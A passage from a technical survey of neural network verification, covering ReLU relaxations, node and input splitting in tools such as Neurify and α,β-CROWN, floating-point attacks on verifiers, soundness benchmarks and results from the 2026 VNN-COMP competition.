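Mao and colleagues also prove that joint relaxations become exact if the analyst changes the problem in either of two ways. One is to add a few nodes that leave the network's function unchanged. If m and n are the true minimum and maximum of the output y, the added part computes

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n),

which equals y whenever y is between m and n. The difference between the two ReLUs is always between 0 and n − m, even for values of y that only the relaxation allows. A joint relaxation includes this constraint, so the final range is exactly [m, n].

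The counterexample has the true range [1, 2], so the added part is 1 + ReLU(y − 1) − ReLU(y − 2), and its lower bound is 1, as required. Relaxing each ReLU with its own triangle does not guarantee this bound. For example, if the computed range of y were [0, 3], the triangles would allow an output of 2/3 at y = 1.

This is impractical for finding bounds because it requires the exact values of m and n in advance, but it means that every continuous piecewise linear function has some ReLU network for which a joint relaxation is exact. With single-neuron relaxations, no such network exists even for max(x₁, x₂).

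The usual network for that maximum, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), needs no added nodes. For inputs in [0, 1], a joint relaxation includes the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, so the output is at most 1. Mao and colleagues point out that k-ReLU still gives an upper bound of 1.5. k-ReLU groups only straddling nodes, and this network has just one. The constraint needed to lower the bound to 1 also involves the node that carries x₂, which is always active.

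The other remedy is to divide the inputs into convex pieces, chosen so that the values each piece produces also form a convex set after every layer. The smallest convex region then adds no unreachable points, and the bounds on each piece are exact. Three pieces are enough for the counterexample:

- If both nodes in the first layer are active, the pairs (u₁, u₂) fill the triangle where u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1.
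- If the second node is inactive, they form the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0).
- If only the first node is inactive, they lie on the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2).

None of these sets contains (1, 1), and the minimum of y on each is 1.

Under the stopping rules Mao and colleagues use, joint relaxations never need more pieces than single-neuron relaxations, and sometimes need far fewer. For a network that computes the maximum of d inputs in [0, 1], a joint relaxation is exact without any division. Relaxing each node separately and splitting nodes into active and inactive cases produces 2^(d−1) pieces, or 1,024 for 11 inputs. The comparison assumes that the single-neuron method continues until every node is stable, but a practical verifier can stop as soon as its bounds prove the property.

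Each joint bound also takes longer to compute, so using fewer pieces may not shorten the running time. Mao and colleagues leave a practical algorithm for choosing the pieces to future work. They cite an earlier study in which combining joint relaxations with branch and bound performed best overall when the relaxations were applied before splitting began. Shmuel and Katz also apply them before splitting.

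## Splitting straddling nodes and reducing their number

If a bound is still inconclusive after tightening, the analyst can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately. *Branch and bound* keeps dividing the cases whose bounds are too loose to give a proof, until every case is proved or the program finds a real counterexample.

Analyses commonly divide a case either by halving an input range or by picking a straddling node and treating it as active in one new case and inactive in the other.

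### Halving an input range

Halving an input range usually narrows the computed range of every node that depends on that input. Some nodes stop straddling zero, and the others have smaller errors.

The ReluVal paper gives a limit on the error that remains. Let w(X) be the width of the widest input range, and suppose the computed output range for any smaller box is at most L times as wide as that box. If the program divides every input range into N equal parts, the computed range for each piece is at most L·w(X)/N wide. This range contains at least one value that the network really produces, so it can extend beyond the true range by at most its own width at either end. The total excess width over all pieces is therefore at most

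2L·w(X)/N.

Dividing each input's range into N parts brings the excess toward zero as N grows, even with crude bounds. However, d inputs then produce Nᵈ pieces. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network give 100,000 pieces with N = 10, and the 784 pixels of a digit image give about 10²³⁶ with N = 2. A program that divides only the undecided pieces needs fewer, but the number still grows with d.

The number of quantities that vary independently matters more than the number of inputs, and it can be far smaller. Wang and colleagues tested Neurify on ten images with a self-driving network that has 30,000 inputs. When each pixel could vary independently by up to 2, Neurify proved for one image that the steering angle stayed within 30 degrees of the original. When each could vary by up to 5, it proved this for none. For brightness changes of up to 10, it proved this for all ten, because brightness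 changes all pixels together and Neurify can therefore halve all their ranges at once.

### Fixing a node as active or inactive

Splitting a node removes its relaxation error completely, because its pre-activation p cannot change sign within either case. Neurify uses this in a refinement loop with three steps:

1. It chooses a straddling node, preferring one whose input has a large effect on the output.
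2. It creates one case with p > 0 and one with p ≤ 0, and recomputes the output expressions for each.
3. It asks a linear solver whether any input in the box satisfies both the case's condition and the relaxed condition for a violation.

If neither case has a solution, the property holds. Otherwise, Neurify runs the network on the solver's solution to check whether it violates the property. If it doesn't, Neurify splits another node.

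In deeper layers, p has only a lower expression L and an upper expression U. The solver can then use U ≥ 0 for the active case and L ≤ 0 for the inactive one, because neither condition excludes an input that belongs to its case. Wang and colleagues write a single expression for simplicity.

They also prove that splitting all n straddling nodes gives the exact reachable set. The splits produce up to 2ⁿ cases, and in each case every node is either active or inactive. No node needs a relaxation, so the output in each case is an exact linear expression in the inputs, as in a network without straddling nodes. The outputs from all the cases together form the exact reachable set.

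The program must keep each case's conditions when it evaluates the expression. In example A, the output in the inactive case is y = −x, which has the range [−1, 2] over the whole input range [−2, 1]. The condition x ≤ 0 is needed to get the correct range, [0, 2].

This procedure takes 2ⁿ steps in the worst case. Nobody has proved that every exact method needs that many, and NP-completeness does not imply it. Many combinations are contradictory, and others need no further splitting because their bounds already prove the property.

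### Both kinds of split in example B

In example B, separate upper lines for a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ give s ≤ 3, while the true maximum is 2. The table shows what each division achieves with the same kind of lines:

| Division | Cases | Upper bound on s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Node a only | 2 | 3 |
| Nodes a and b | 4 | 2 |
| Either input halved | 2 | 8/3 |
| Both inputs halved | 4 | 5/2 |
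| Both inputs divided into quarters | 16 | 9/4 |

Splitting only a does not lower the bound. In the active case,

s ≤ a + (b + 2)/2 = 1 + 3x₁/2 + x₂/2,

which still reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. There b is 0, and its upper line has an error of 1. If the analyst splits b as well, no relaxation error remains and the bound is exact.

Halving the range of x₁ immediately tightens the upper bound. For x₁ in [0, 1], both pre-activations range over [−1, 2] instead of [−2, 2], so the upper lines add up to 4(x₁ + 1)/3, which is at most 8/3. The other half has a smaller upper bound, 4/3. Halving the range of x₂ instead also gives an upper bound of 8/3.

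Dividing both inputs into N equal parts gives a bound of 2 + 1/N for N = 1 and every even N, so the error shrinks at the rate given by the ReluVal formula but never reaches zero. The piece next to x₁ = x₂ = 1 always contains inputs on both sides of b = 0. Splitting the two nodes produces four cases and gives the exact answer.

### Enforcing a split during back-substitution

Replacing a split node by its input p or by 0 does not always improve a bound. Suppose the node has a positive coefficient in a lower bound on the output. Back-substitution then uses the node's lower line αp, and alpha-CROWN can already choose α = 1 or α = 0, which gives the same expressions as the active and inactive cases. The split can therefore improve this bound only if the analysis also uses the sign of p in each case as a constraint.

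Neurify passes that condition to a linear solver. β-CROWN, published in 2021, builds it into back-substitution instead, which is much easier to run on a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues list it as a core part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines it with optimised slopes. For a lower bound, it works as follows:

1. It back-substitutes from the output as usual until it reaches a split node.
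2. If the node is active in this case, it replaces the output by p and subtracts βp. If the node is inactive, it replaces the output by 0 and adds βp. Here β is a multiplier of zero or more.
3. It continues to the inputs and evaluates the resulting expression over the whole input box.
4. It adjusts all the multipliers, together with the slopes of the remaining straddling nodes, by gradient ascent on the bound. Any multiplier that becomes negative goes back to 0.

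At any input that belongs to the case, the extra term in step 2 is zero or negative, so it cannot raise the expression. Every β ≥ 0 therefore gives a sound lower bound. An upper bound uses the opposite signs.

The inactive case of example A shows why an extra term that lowers the expression can still raise the bound. The condition is x ≤ 0, so

y = −x ≥ −x + βx = −(1 − β)x.

When β is between 0 and 1, the minimum of the right-hand side over the whole range [−2, 1] is −(1 − β). It rises from −1 at β = 0 to the exact value, 0, at β = 1. The β term raises the expression for positive x, which this case excludes, and reduces it only for negative x, where the expression was high enough that this does not lower the minimum.

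### Choosing which node to split

Splitting a poorly chosen node doubles the number of cases without improving the bound, as splitting only node a did in example B. Neurify chooses the node with the largest gradient of the output with respect to the node's input. This gradient measures how strongly the node influences the output, but not how loose its relaxation is.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, criticise rules that rely on the width of a node's range or on an average over all inputs. Their rule uses the input where the bound fails. Suppose wᵀx + b is a linear lower bound on a safety margin that should stay positive. This bound is smallest over the box when each input with a zero or positive coefficient in w takes its lower limit and every other input takes its upper limit. Finding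 this point takes almost no extra work, because back-substitution has already produced w.

The program runs the network at that point. If the actual output violates the property, the search ends. Otherwise, the program compares each straddling node's line with the true ReLU output and looks for errors that push the bound towards a violation. Errors in the opposite direction do not matter.

Li and colleagues give an example with two nodes of equal weight. The first ranges over [−2, 18] and has a pre-activation of 8 at the failing point, where its upper line is too high by 1. The second ranges over [−4, 4] and has a pre-activation of 0 at that point, where its upper line is too high by 2. A rule based on width would split the first node, although the second contributes twice as much error.

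Choosing the node with the largest maximum error, −ul/(u − l), would also pick the second node here, since the maximum is 1.8 for the first node and 2 for the second. That rule can fail too. If the first node ranged over [−6, 18] and had a pre-activation of 14, the rule would pick it because its maximum error would be 4.5, although its error at the failing point would still be only 1.

Output gradients don't distinguish the two nodes in example B, because both have weight 1. The upper bound s ≤ x₁ + 2 is largest at x₁ = 1, for any x₂. If we take x₂ = −1, the pre-activations are a = 0 and b = 2. The upper line for a is off by 1 there and the one for b is exact, so the rule splits a. In the inactive case, s ≤ (b + 2)/2 ≤ 2, so no further split is needed. In the active case, the bound is largest at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where b = 0, so the rule splits b. This proves s ≤ 2 with three cases instead of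 four.

Li and colleagues added their rule to α,β-CROWN and report smaller search trees and shorter running times on networks for digits and small photographs. *Learning to Split* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, to learn a rule for which ReLU to split next.

### What refinement achieved in Neurify

Wang and colleagues measured the benefit of splitting on a convolutional digit network with 4,804 ReLUs. They used 100 random images and counted how many Neurify left undecided with and without its refinement loop. The last two columns divide the cases it settled with refinement into proofs and violations:

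| Allowed change per pixel | Undecided without refinement | Undecided with refinement | Proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

Refinement helped most with proofs at a change of 5, where it settled 46 more images, at most two of them violations. For the three largest changes, splitting mostly helped Neurify find counterexamples, since 84 of the 85 additional images it settled were violations. These three sizes account for more than half of the average gain of 18.88 cases that Wang and colleagues report over the eight sizes they tested.

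They also found that, for 97 properties that Neurify proved, the running time grew exponentially with the depth of the search tree. A few more levels of splitting can therefore keep a proof from finishing within the time limit.

### Updating hidden bounds after a split

Splitting one node can also tighten the bounds on others. If one node is inactive, the remaining inputs may keep a second node on one side of zero. Verifiers often don't use this information because recomputing all the hidden bounds for every case takes too much computation. They keep the hidden bounds from the start of the search and optimise only the output bound.

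In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) describe a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 nodes. In this network, 800 to 1,600 nodes straddle zero. A full recomputation can take 10 seconds per case, while keeping the old linear expressions and evaluating them over a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds.

*Relaxed clipping* finds a smaller box of inputs. Suppose every input x that still matters satisfies a linear condition gᵀx + h ≤ 0. For a coordinate xᵢ with a positive coefficient gᵢ, the program sets all the other terms to their smallest possible values and solves for xᵢ, which gives a new upper limit on xᵢ. If gᵢ is negative, the same calculation gives a new lower limit.

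The condition can come from a split or from the property itself. Suppose the analyst wants to prove s ≤ 2.5 in example B. Since s ≤ x₁ + 2, a violation would need x₁ > 0.5, so the program can reduce the range of x₁ from [−1, 1] to [0.5, 1]. Both pre-activations then range over [−0.5, 2], and their upper lines give

s ≤ 0.8(2x₁ + 1) ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property without splitting anything.

A box cannot always represent the condition well. In example B, the condition a ≥ 0 removes half of the input square but leaves the range of each input unchanged. *Complete clipping* therefore applies the condition directly to each hidden node's bound. Let the node have the lower expression vᵀx + c, and let the box have centre x̂ and half-widths εⱼ. The best lower bound under the condition is the maximum, over β ≥ 0, of

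(v + βg)ᵀx̂ − Σ |vⱼ + βgⱼ|εⱼ + c + βh.

This applies the idea behind β-CROWN to a hidden node with a single multiplier. The function is piecewise linear, and every local maximum is a global maximum. If some input satisfies the condition, the program therefore only needs to check β = 0 and the positive values −vⱼ/gⱼ at which a coefficient is zero. In the inactive case of example A, v = −1 and g = 1, so the only such value is β = 1, which gave the exact bound.

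With several conditions, the program optimises one multiplier at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, one round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while a commercial linear programming solver took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy, even when limited to ten iterations. Clipping reduced the number of cases by up to 96% on some benchmark problems.

### Cutting the inputs along a node's boundary

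Another way to combine the two kinds of split is to divide the input space along the boundary where a node switches on. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, explain the benefit with a network that computes a maximum,

max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with both inputs in [0, 1].

As before, straight lines give an upper bound of 3/2. If the program repeatedly halves the range of x₁ and keeps the upper half, the bound becomes 4/3, then 6/5, and (2ⁿ + 2)/(2ⁿ + 1) after n halvings. It never reaches the true maximum, 1. Halving the range of x₂ as well does not fix this, because the corner piece next to x₁ = x₂ = 1 always contains inputs on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂.

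Splitting along that line requires only two pieces. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, rotates the coordinates so that the cut is parallel to an axis, then encloses each piece in a box in the new coordinates. On the piece where x₂ ≥ x₁, the first pass still gives 3/2, because the rotated box includes inputs outside the original square. But it also shows that the node is active. DCut then uses this fact to repeat the analysis in the original coordinates, and the output becomes x₂, which is at most 1.

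For a deeper node, the boundary p = 0 may be bent, because p depends on earlier ReLUs. DCut instead uses the node's lower and upper expressions, L and U, to create up to three pieces: one where the node is active (L ≥ 0), one where it is inactive (U ≤ 0), and one where it remains undecided (L ≤ 0 ≤ U). *PREMAP* (2024), a framework for approximating the set of inputs that lead to a given output, uses a single flat cut at any linear function between L and U. In its experiments, splitting inputs worked well in low dimensions, but scaling to high dimensions required splitting ReLUs.

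On the ACAS Xu networks, DCut analysed fewer pieces than ReluVal in 93.53% of cases. In one case it needed 17,532 pieces to prove the property, while ReluVal needed 621,592. However, DCut was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because it solves linear programs to find each new box. The cuts may not account for the whole reduction in pieces, because DCut also uses Neurify's straight lines, whereas the published version of ReluVal uses constants.

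### Training a network to have fewer straddling nodes

The number of straddling nodes also depends on the weights, so training can reduce it. In Zhou and colleagues' network, the 800 to 1,600 straddling nodes make up 13% to 26% of all nodes. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) argues that the number of straddling nodes matters more for verification than the size of the network. A network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need splitting, is likely to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need splitting.

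Finding a node's true range during training would take too long, so the training program uses computed bounds l and u. It can add a penalty for nodes with l < 0 < u, which encourages weights that move the whole range to one side of zero. This makes nodes stable in a way that the verifier can confirm from its bounds.

The penalty can conflict with fitting the data and so reduce accuracy. A network without straddling nodes on an input box is linear there, which limits the functions it can represent. In example A, adding 2 to the first node's pre-activation would make it always active on [−2, 1]. The output would then be constant, ReLU(x + 2) − x = 2, instead of falling from 2 to 0 as x rises from −2 to 0. A classifier may be less restricted, since it can be linear around each image and still behave differently around different images. A heavier penalty or a larger box limits these differences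 more.

### Adding straddling nodes without changing the function

The reverse change is possible at no cost in accuracy. Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, introduced a tool called Relusplitter that replaces stable nodes with groups of nodes computing the same function. For an always active node with pre-activation p, it chooses a number τ between l and u and uses the identity

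p = ReLU(p − τ) − ReLU(τ − p) + τ.

Both new ReLUs straddle zero, because p can be smaller or larger than τ. A third node in an extra layer combines their outputs to recover the original value. The tool can also scale the two nodes differently, which makes some relaxations less accurate.

In Li and Nguyen's example, p ranges over [3, 7] and τ is 4.5, so the new pre-activations range over [−1.5, 2.5] and [−2.5, 1.5]. The number of straddling nodes in the network rises from two to four, and the number of possible combinations from 4 to 16. With a separate triangle for each node, the recovered value can differ from p by up to 0.94 in either direction, although the original node had no error.

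The increase is partly artificial. The two new nodes cannot both be active, so at most 8 of the 16 combinations can occur. If a verifier fixes one node as active and updates the other's bounds, the other becomes inactive. A joint relaxation of the pair can also recover the linear relationship ReLU(q) − ReLU(−q) = q, where q = p − τ, and remove the error without splitting.

Even so, the change slowed verifiers more than fivefold on average on a benchmark of fully connected digit networks. On some convolutional and residual networks, verifiers had solved properties in less than 120 seconds before the change but could not solve them within 1,200 seconds after it. The networks compute the same function before and after the change, so the slowdown comes from how they represent it.

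Verifiers have since become better at such problems. Ladner and colleagues report that two tools solved all 120 instances of the Relusplitter benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, with three times the usual time limit for the modified networks. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) points out that destabilising nodes varies only one source of difficulty. On another benchmark, at most two of the five verifiers tested could prove any one of seven hard instances. The paper links these failures to how sensitive the output margin is when many inputs vary.

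### Properties that still time out

Networks trained for certification should be among the easiest to verify, but some of their properties remain out of reach. Ladner and colleagues describe six convolutional networks of this kind. For each, α,β-CROWN checked robustness for 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The allowed change is a fraction of the full range of a pixel value, and certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool proved robustness:

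| Images and allowed change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
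| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

About 5% of the properties (2,994 of 60,000) timed out. A larger allowed change normally makes more nodes straddle zero, yet the CIFAR-10 networks trained for the larger change had far fewer timeouts. Their training probably made them easier to analyse, but their ordinary accuracy is more than 26 percentage points lower. This training method does not target node stability alone, so the accuracy gap is only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost by making nodes stable.

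The 2026 competition included 60 of these properties, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. Eighteen had timed out in the earlier test, and another 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. The best tool solved 38 of the 60, proving 27 and finding counterexamples to 11. The rules allow at most six hours for a whole benchmark, so the time limit per property averaged at most six minutes.

Timeouts can also make it impossible to tell which network is more robust. For the smaller change on CIFAR-10, the standard network has a higher certified accuracy than the wide network, 66.04% against 60.28%. If every property that timed out actually held, the wide network would be ahead, 74.61% against 72.62%.

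## Judging a computed bound and choosing a method

Suppose a program reports that an output never exceeds 3. The bound may be loose, like the straight-line bound in example B, where the true maximum is 2. It may also be false because of rounding or a programming error. An analyst should check for both problems before relying on the bound or running a slower analysis.

### Measuring how loose a bound is

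The network's output on any allowed input is a lower bound on the true maximum. If the computed upper bound is U and the largest output found so far is v, the true maximum lies between v and U, so U is too high by at most U − v. In example B, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives an output of 2, so a bound of 3 is too high by at most 1. If U − v is small, a better method can't lower the bound much. If v is larger than U, the computed bound is wrong, because the network can produce an output above it.

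Sampling finds extreme outputs well when few inputs vary. Ladner and colleagues describe SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 verification competition (VNN-COMP) that spreads sample points evenly over the input box, then improves the most extreme ones by numerical optimisation. It uses the resulting output range as the true range. Because a sampled range can be too narrow, SobolBox's answers are not proofs. It still gave accepted answers to all 32 properties of a benchmark with two inputs and all 60 properties of a benchmark with four inputs. On a sentence classifier with 30 inputs, it settled 203 of 1,080.

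Random sampling is almost useless for finding a maximum when hundreds of inputs vary. Take the sum of 784 inputs, each in [−1, 1]. Its maximum is 784, but its standard deviation over random inputs is only about 16, so even a million samples will almost certainly stay below 100. A gradient attack finds the maximum in one step, because the gradient is positive for every input and the attack moves each one to its upper end. On a real network the gradient changes from place to place, so the attack takes many small steps, moves back into the input box whenever a step leaves it, and restarts from several points. A good starting point is the input where the computed linear bound is largest.

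An attack can stop at a local maximum, so a large gap between U and v may come from a poor search. On a small network, mixed-integer programming can compute the true value. The program needs one whole-number variable for each straddling node. Example B has two such nodes, and the program returns exactly 2. MIPVerify, for instance, uses the commercial solver Gurobi to find a classifier's smallest margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If the solver runs out of time, its best solution and current bound still give a range for the true value.

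### Finding the cause

Back-substitution produces a linear expression whose largest value over the box is U, reached at some input x*. U exceeds the network's output at x* by exactly the sum of the straddling nodes' errors. A node's error is the gap between its line and its true output at x*, multiplied by the absolute value of its coefficient. Running the network at x* and adding up these errors by layer shows where the bound loses precision. In example B, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, each of the two upper lines is too high by 1/2, which accounts for the whole difference between the bound of 3 and the output of 2.

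This does not show why a node's line is inaccurate. One possible cause is loose pre-activation bounds, so the next step is to count the nodes in each layer whose bounds straddle zero. When the input set is a box, the first layer's bounds are exact, so every straddling node there does take both signs. In deeper layers, some nodes may have bounds that straddle zero even though their pre-activations never change sign. To find candidates, the analyst can record each node's pre-activation during the attack and look for nodes with l < 0 < u whose recorded values all have the same sign.

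To estimate how much tighter hidden-layer bounds would improve the output bound, one can replace each l and u by the smallest and largest pre-activation seen in the samples and recompute the output bound. The result is not a sound bound, because the samples may miss extreme values. But the sampled ranges are no wider than the true ones, so with optimised slopes the result estimates the best output bound that exact hidden-layer bounds could give. For the network that returns ReLU(y) − y, with y from example A, replacing the computed range [−1, 2] for y by the sampled range [0, 2] lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0. In example B the hidden ranges are already exact, so the bound stays at 3.

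If the experiment helps, the analyst should compute tighter hidden-layer bounds that are also sound, by back-substituting from each hidden node and optimising its slopes. If it doesn't, optimising the slopes for the output bound alone is a quick test of whether the choice of lower lines is causing the error. If neither helps, the remaining error usually comes from relaxing each ReLU separately.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
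|---|---|---|
| Many straddling nodes in the first layer | Wide input box | Halve the inputs if there are few, otherwise split nodes |
| Few straddling nodes at first, many in later layers | Loose hidden-layer bounds | Back-substitute from hidden nodes |
| Large gain from optimising the slopes | Unsuitable fixed lower lines | Use alpha-CROWN |
| No gain from better slopes or hidden-layer bounds | ReLUs relaxed separately | Add joint constraints or split nodes |
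| Tight bounds on two scores, loose bound on their difference | Lost dependence between the scores | Back-substitute the difference itself |

Hidden-layer bounds can still be too loose after splitting begins. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers of α,β-CROWN, who report that tightening these bounds and discarding settled parts of the input space more than halved the running time on properties about controller stability.

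### How rounding can make a bound false

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation, so a computed upper bound can be slightly below the true maximum. To prevent this, ReluVal rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, which is called outward rounding.

Outward rounding keeps a bound valid for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network also rounds, and its result can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. If a program computes 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right, rounding removes the 1 and the result is 0. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, the result is 1. A verifier that uses the second order gets the interval [1, 1], even with outward rounding. This interval contains the exact answer but excludes the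 0 that a deployed network using the first order returns.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this difference to attack verifiers. They built networks that detect features of the computer running them, such as the order and precision of its operations, and use those features to mislead the verifier. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that bounding the deployed network's output takes much more computation than bounding the exact network's.

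Rounding can also defeat a verifier on a network that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify on two ordinary image classifiers, one for digits and one for small colour photographs:

1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove that the classification was robust. A brightness lower by less than one part in ten million was enough to make the proof fail.
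2. They used the solver to find the allowed change that brought the classifier closest to a wrong answer.
3. They made tiny random changes to that image, keeping those that reduced the margin, until the running network misclassified it.

They tried 32 images from each data set on five implementations of the same network, a total of 320 cases. The attack succeeded in 82 cases, with at least one success on every implementation. In 18 of the 82, the running network already misclassified the image from the second step. The attack succeeded most often, in 32 of 64 cases, on the implementation that used a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors.

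Exact methods are particularly exposed because they can prove properties that hold with almost no margin. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds happened to provide a safety margin. MIPVerify declared all of them robust.

That protection disappears if an attacker can choose the network. Jia and Rinard built a network in which CROWN proved that one node was never active. The correct class had a constant score of 0.0000001, so even a tiny positive output from that node would change the answer. CROWN had merged several always-active layers into one, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but rounds differently. Jia and Rinard found inputs that changed the answer on all five implementations.

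Requiring a larger margin does not solve this, because an attacker can multiply the scores by ten million and make both the margin and the error look normal. Verifying a slightly larger input range gives no guarantee either. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers account for rounding throughout their calculations and that developers specify which implementations the result covers. DeepZ and DeepPoly track rounding for the standard way of computing a weighted sum, but changing the convolution method or using lower-precision hardware can invalidate the guarantee. PyRAT's developers state that their zonotope-based verifier is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. That statement does not cover the graphics processors PyRAT also uses for large networks.

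Another solution is to restrict every activation to multiples of s₀ and every weight to multiples of s₁. An exact weighted sum without a constant term is then a multiple of s₀s₁, so rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum if the computing error is below half of s₀s₁.

### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Programming mistakes can cause much larger errors than rounding does, and they are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property of a set of image transformers, and no other tool could find a counterexample. The organisers later traced the result to a problem with an external solver.

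Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built tests with known answers in *SoundnessBench*. For each chosen image, they pick a random change within the allowed range and train the network to misclassify the changed image, while also training it to resist gradient attacks everywhere else. They keep the margin of the planted error small because a large margin makes the error easier to find. They then remove any case where a stronger attack succeeds. Half of the original examples have no planted error, so a developer cannot assume that every property is false.

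The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reports a proof for a property that has one of these counterexamples must have a bug, and the tests exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The 2026 competition included a version with 60 properties. α,β-CROWN found 45 valid counterexamples, while the plain gradient attack in another tool, SuperSimple, found none. An analyst relying on that attack could easily have mistaken real violations for loose bounds.

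Passing such a test does not prove a verifier correct. Sampling is another check, and it works on any network. The verifier ACT compares values from sampled runs with the computed bounds. If a pre-activation falls outside [l, u] by more than rounding error can explain, the verifier has a bug, even if its final answer is right.

### Wrong answers and the tolerance rule in 2026

VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. If tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

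Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so a tool could get credit for a counterexample just outside the allowed inputs even when another tool had correctly proved the property. In 2026, the input had to satisfy its conditions exactly. The organisers then ran the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output also satisfied its conditions exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and could disprove another tool's proof. If the output missed by at most 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but its counterexample could not be used against another tool's result.

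Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output is itself computed with rounding, so a borderline case might come out differently on another machine.

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties on the main set of benchmarks:

| Tool | Penalised answers | Benchmarks where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classification, the rest on 16 others |
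| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Logic formulas encoded as networks |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | Logic formulas encoded as networks |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which have very different consequences. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. The α,β-CROWN penalty was probably also for an invalid counterexample, since no other tool settled that property and so none could have shown a proof to be false. The tables do not show which kind of mistake caused most of the other penalties.

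A proof can be wrong even if the tool that reported it received no penalty. ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of two image transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed properties for which an attack found a counterexample, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof. Marabou's perfect score in 2023 came from the same kind of benchmark. ACT's additional proofs may be correct, but they need independent confirmation.

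### How far relaxation gets without splitting

α,β-CROWN won the competition with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 1,947 and 1,161. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Both combine optimised linear bounds with splitting on a graphics processor.

SuperSimple is a much simpler tool that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote as a baseline for people without specialist knowledge or large computers. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them proves or disproves the property. It never splits an input range or a node. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs.

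The totals for proofs are not directly comparable, because α,β-CROWN took part in 24 benchmarks and SuperSimple in 17. The detailed tables list SuperSimple on 16 of them. On those, α,β-CROWN proved 1,607 properties, so SuperSimple proved about a third as many:

| Benchmark | Inputs | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | about 4,000 | 120 | 121 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 784 or 3,072 | 21 | 25 |
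| Distorted digits | 792 | 53 | 64 |
| SoundnessBench | about 12,000 | 11 | 14 |
| Logic formulas | 2 to 100 | 31 | 50 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 161 | 418 |
| Relusplitter | 5 to about 3,000 | 28 | 96 |
| Power grid | 22 to 402 | 17 | 62 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 14 | 59 |
| Databases and video streaming | 1 to 308 | 26 | 194 |
| Object detection | 8,112 | 8 | 66 |
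| Safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Certified training | 3,072 or more | 0 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 9,408 | 0 | 139 |

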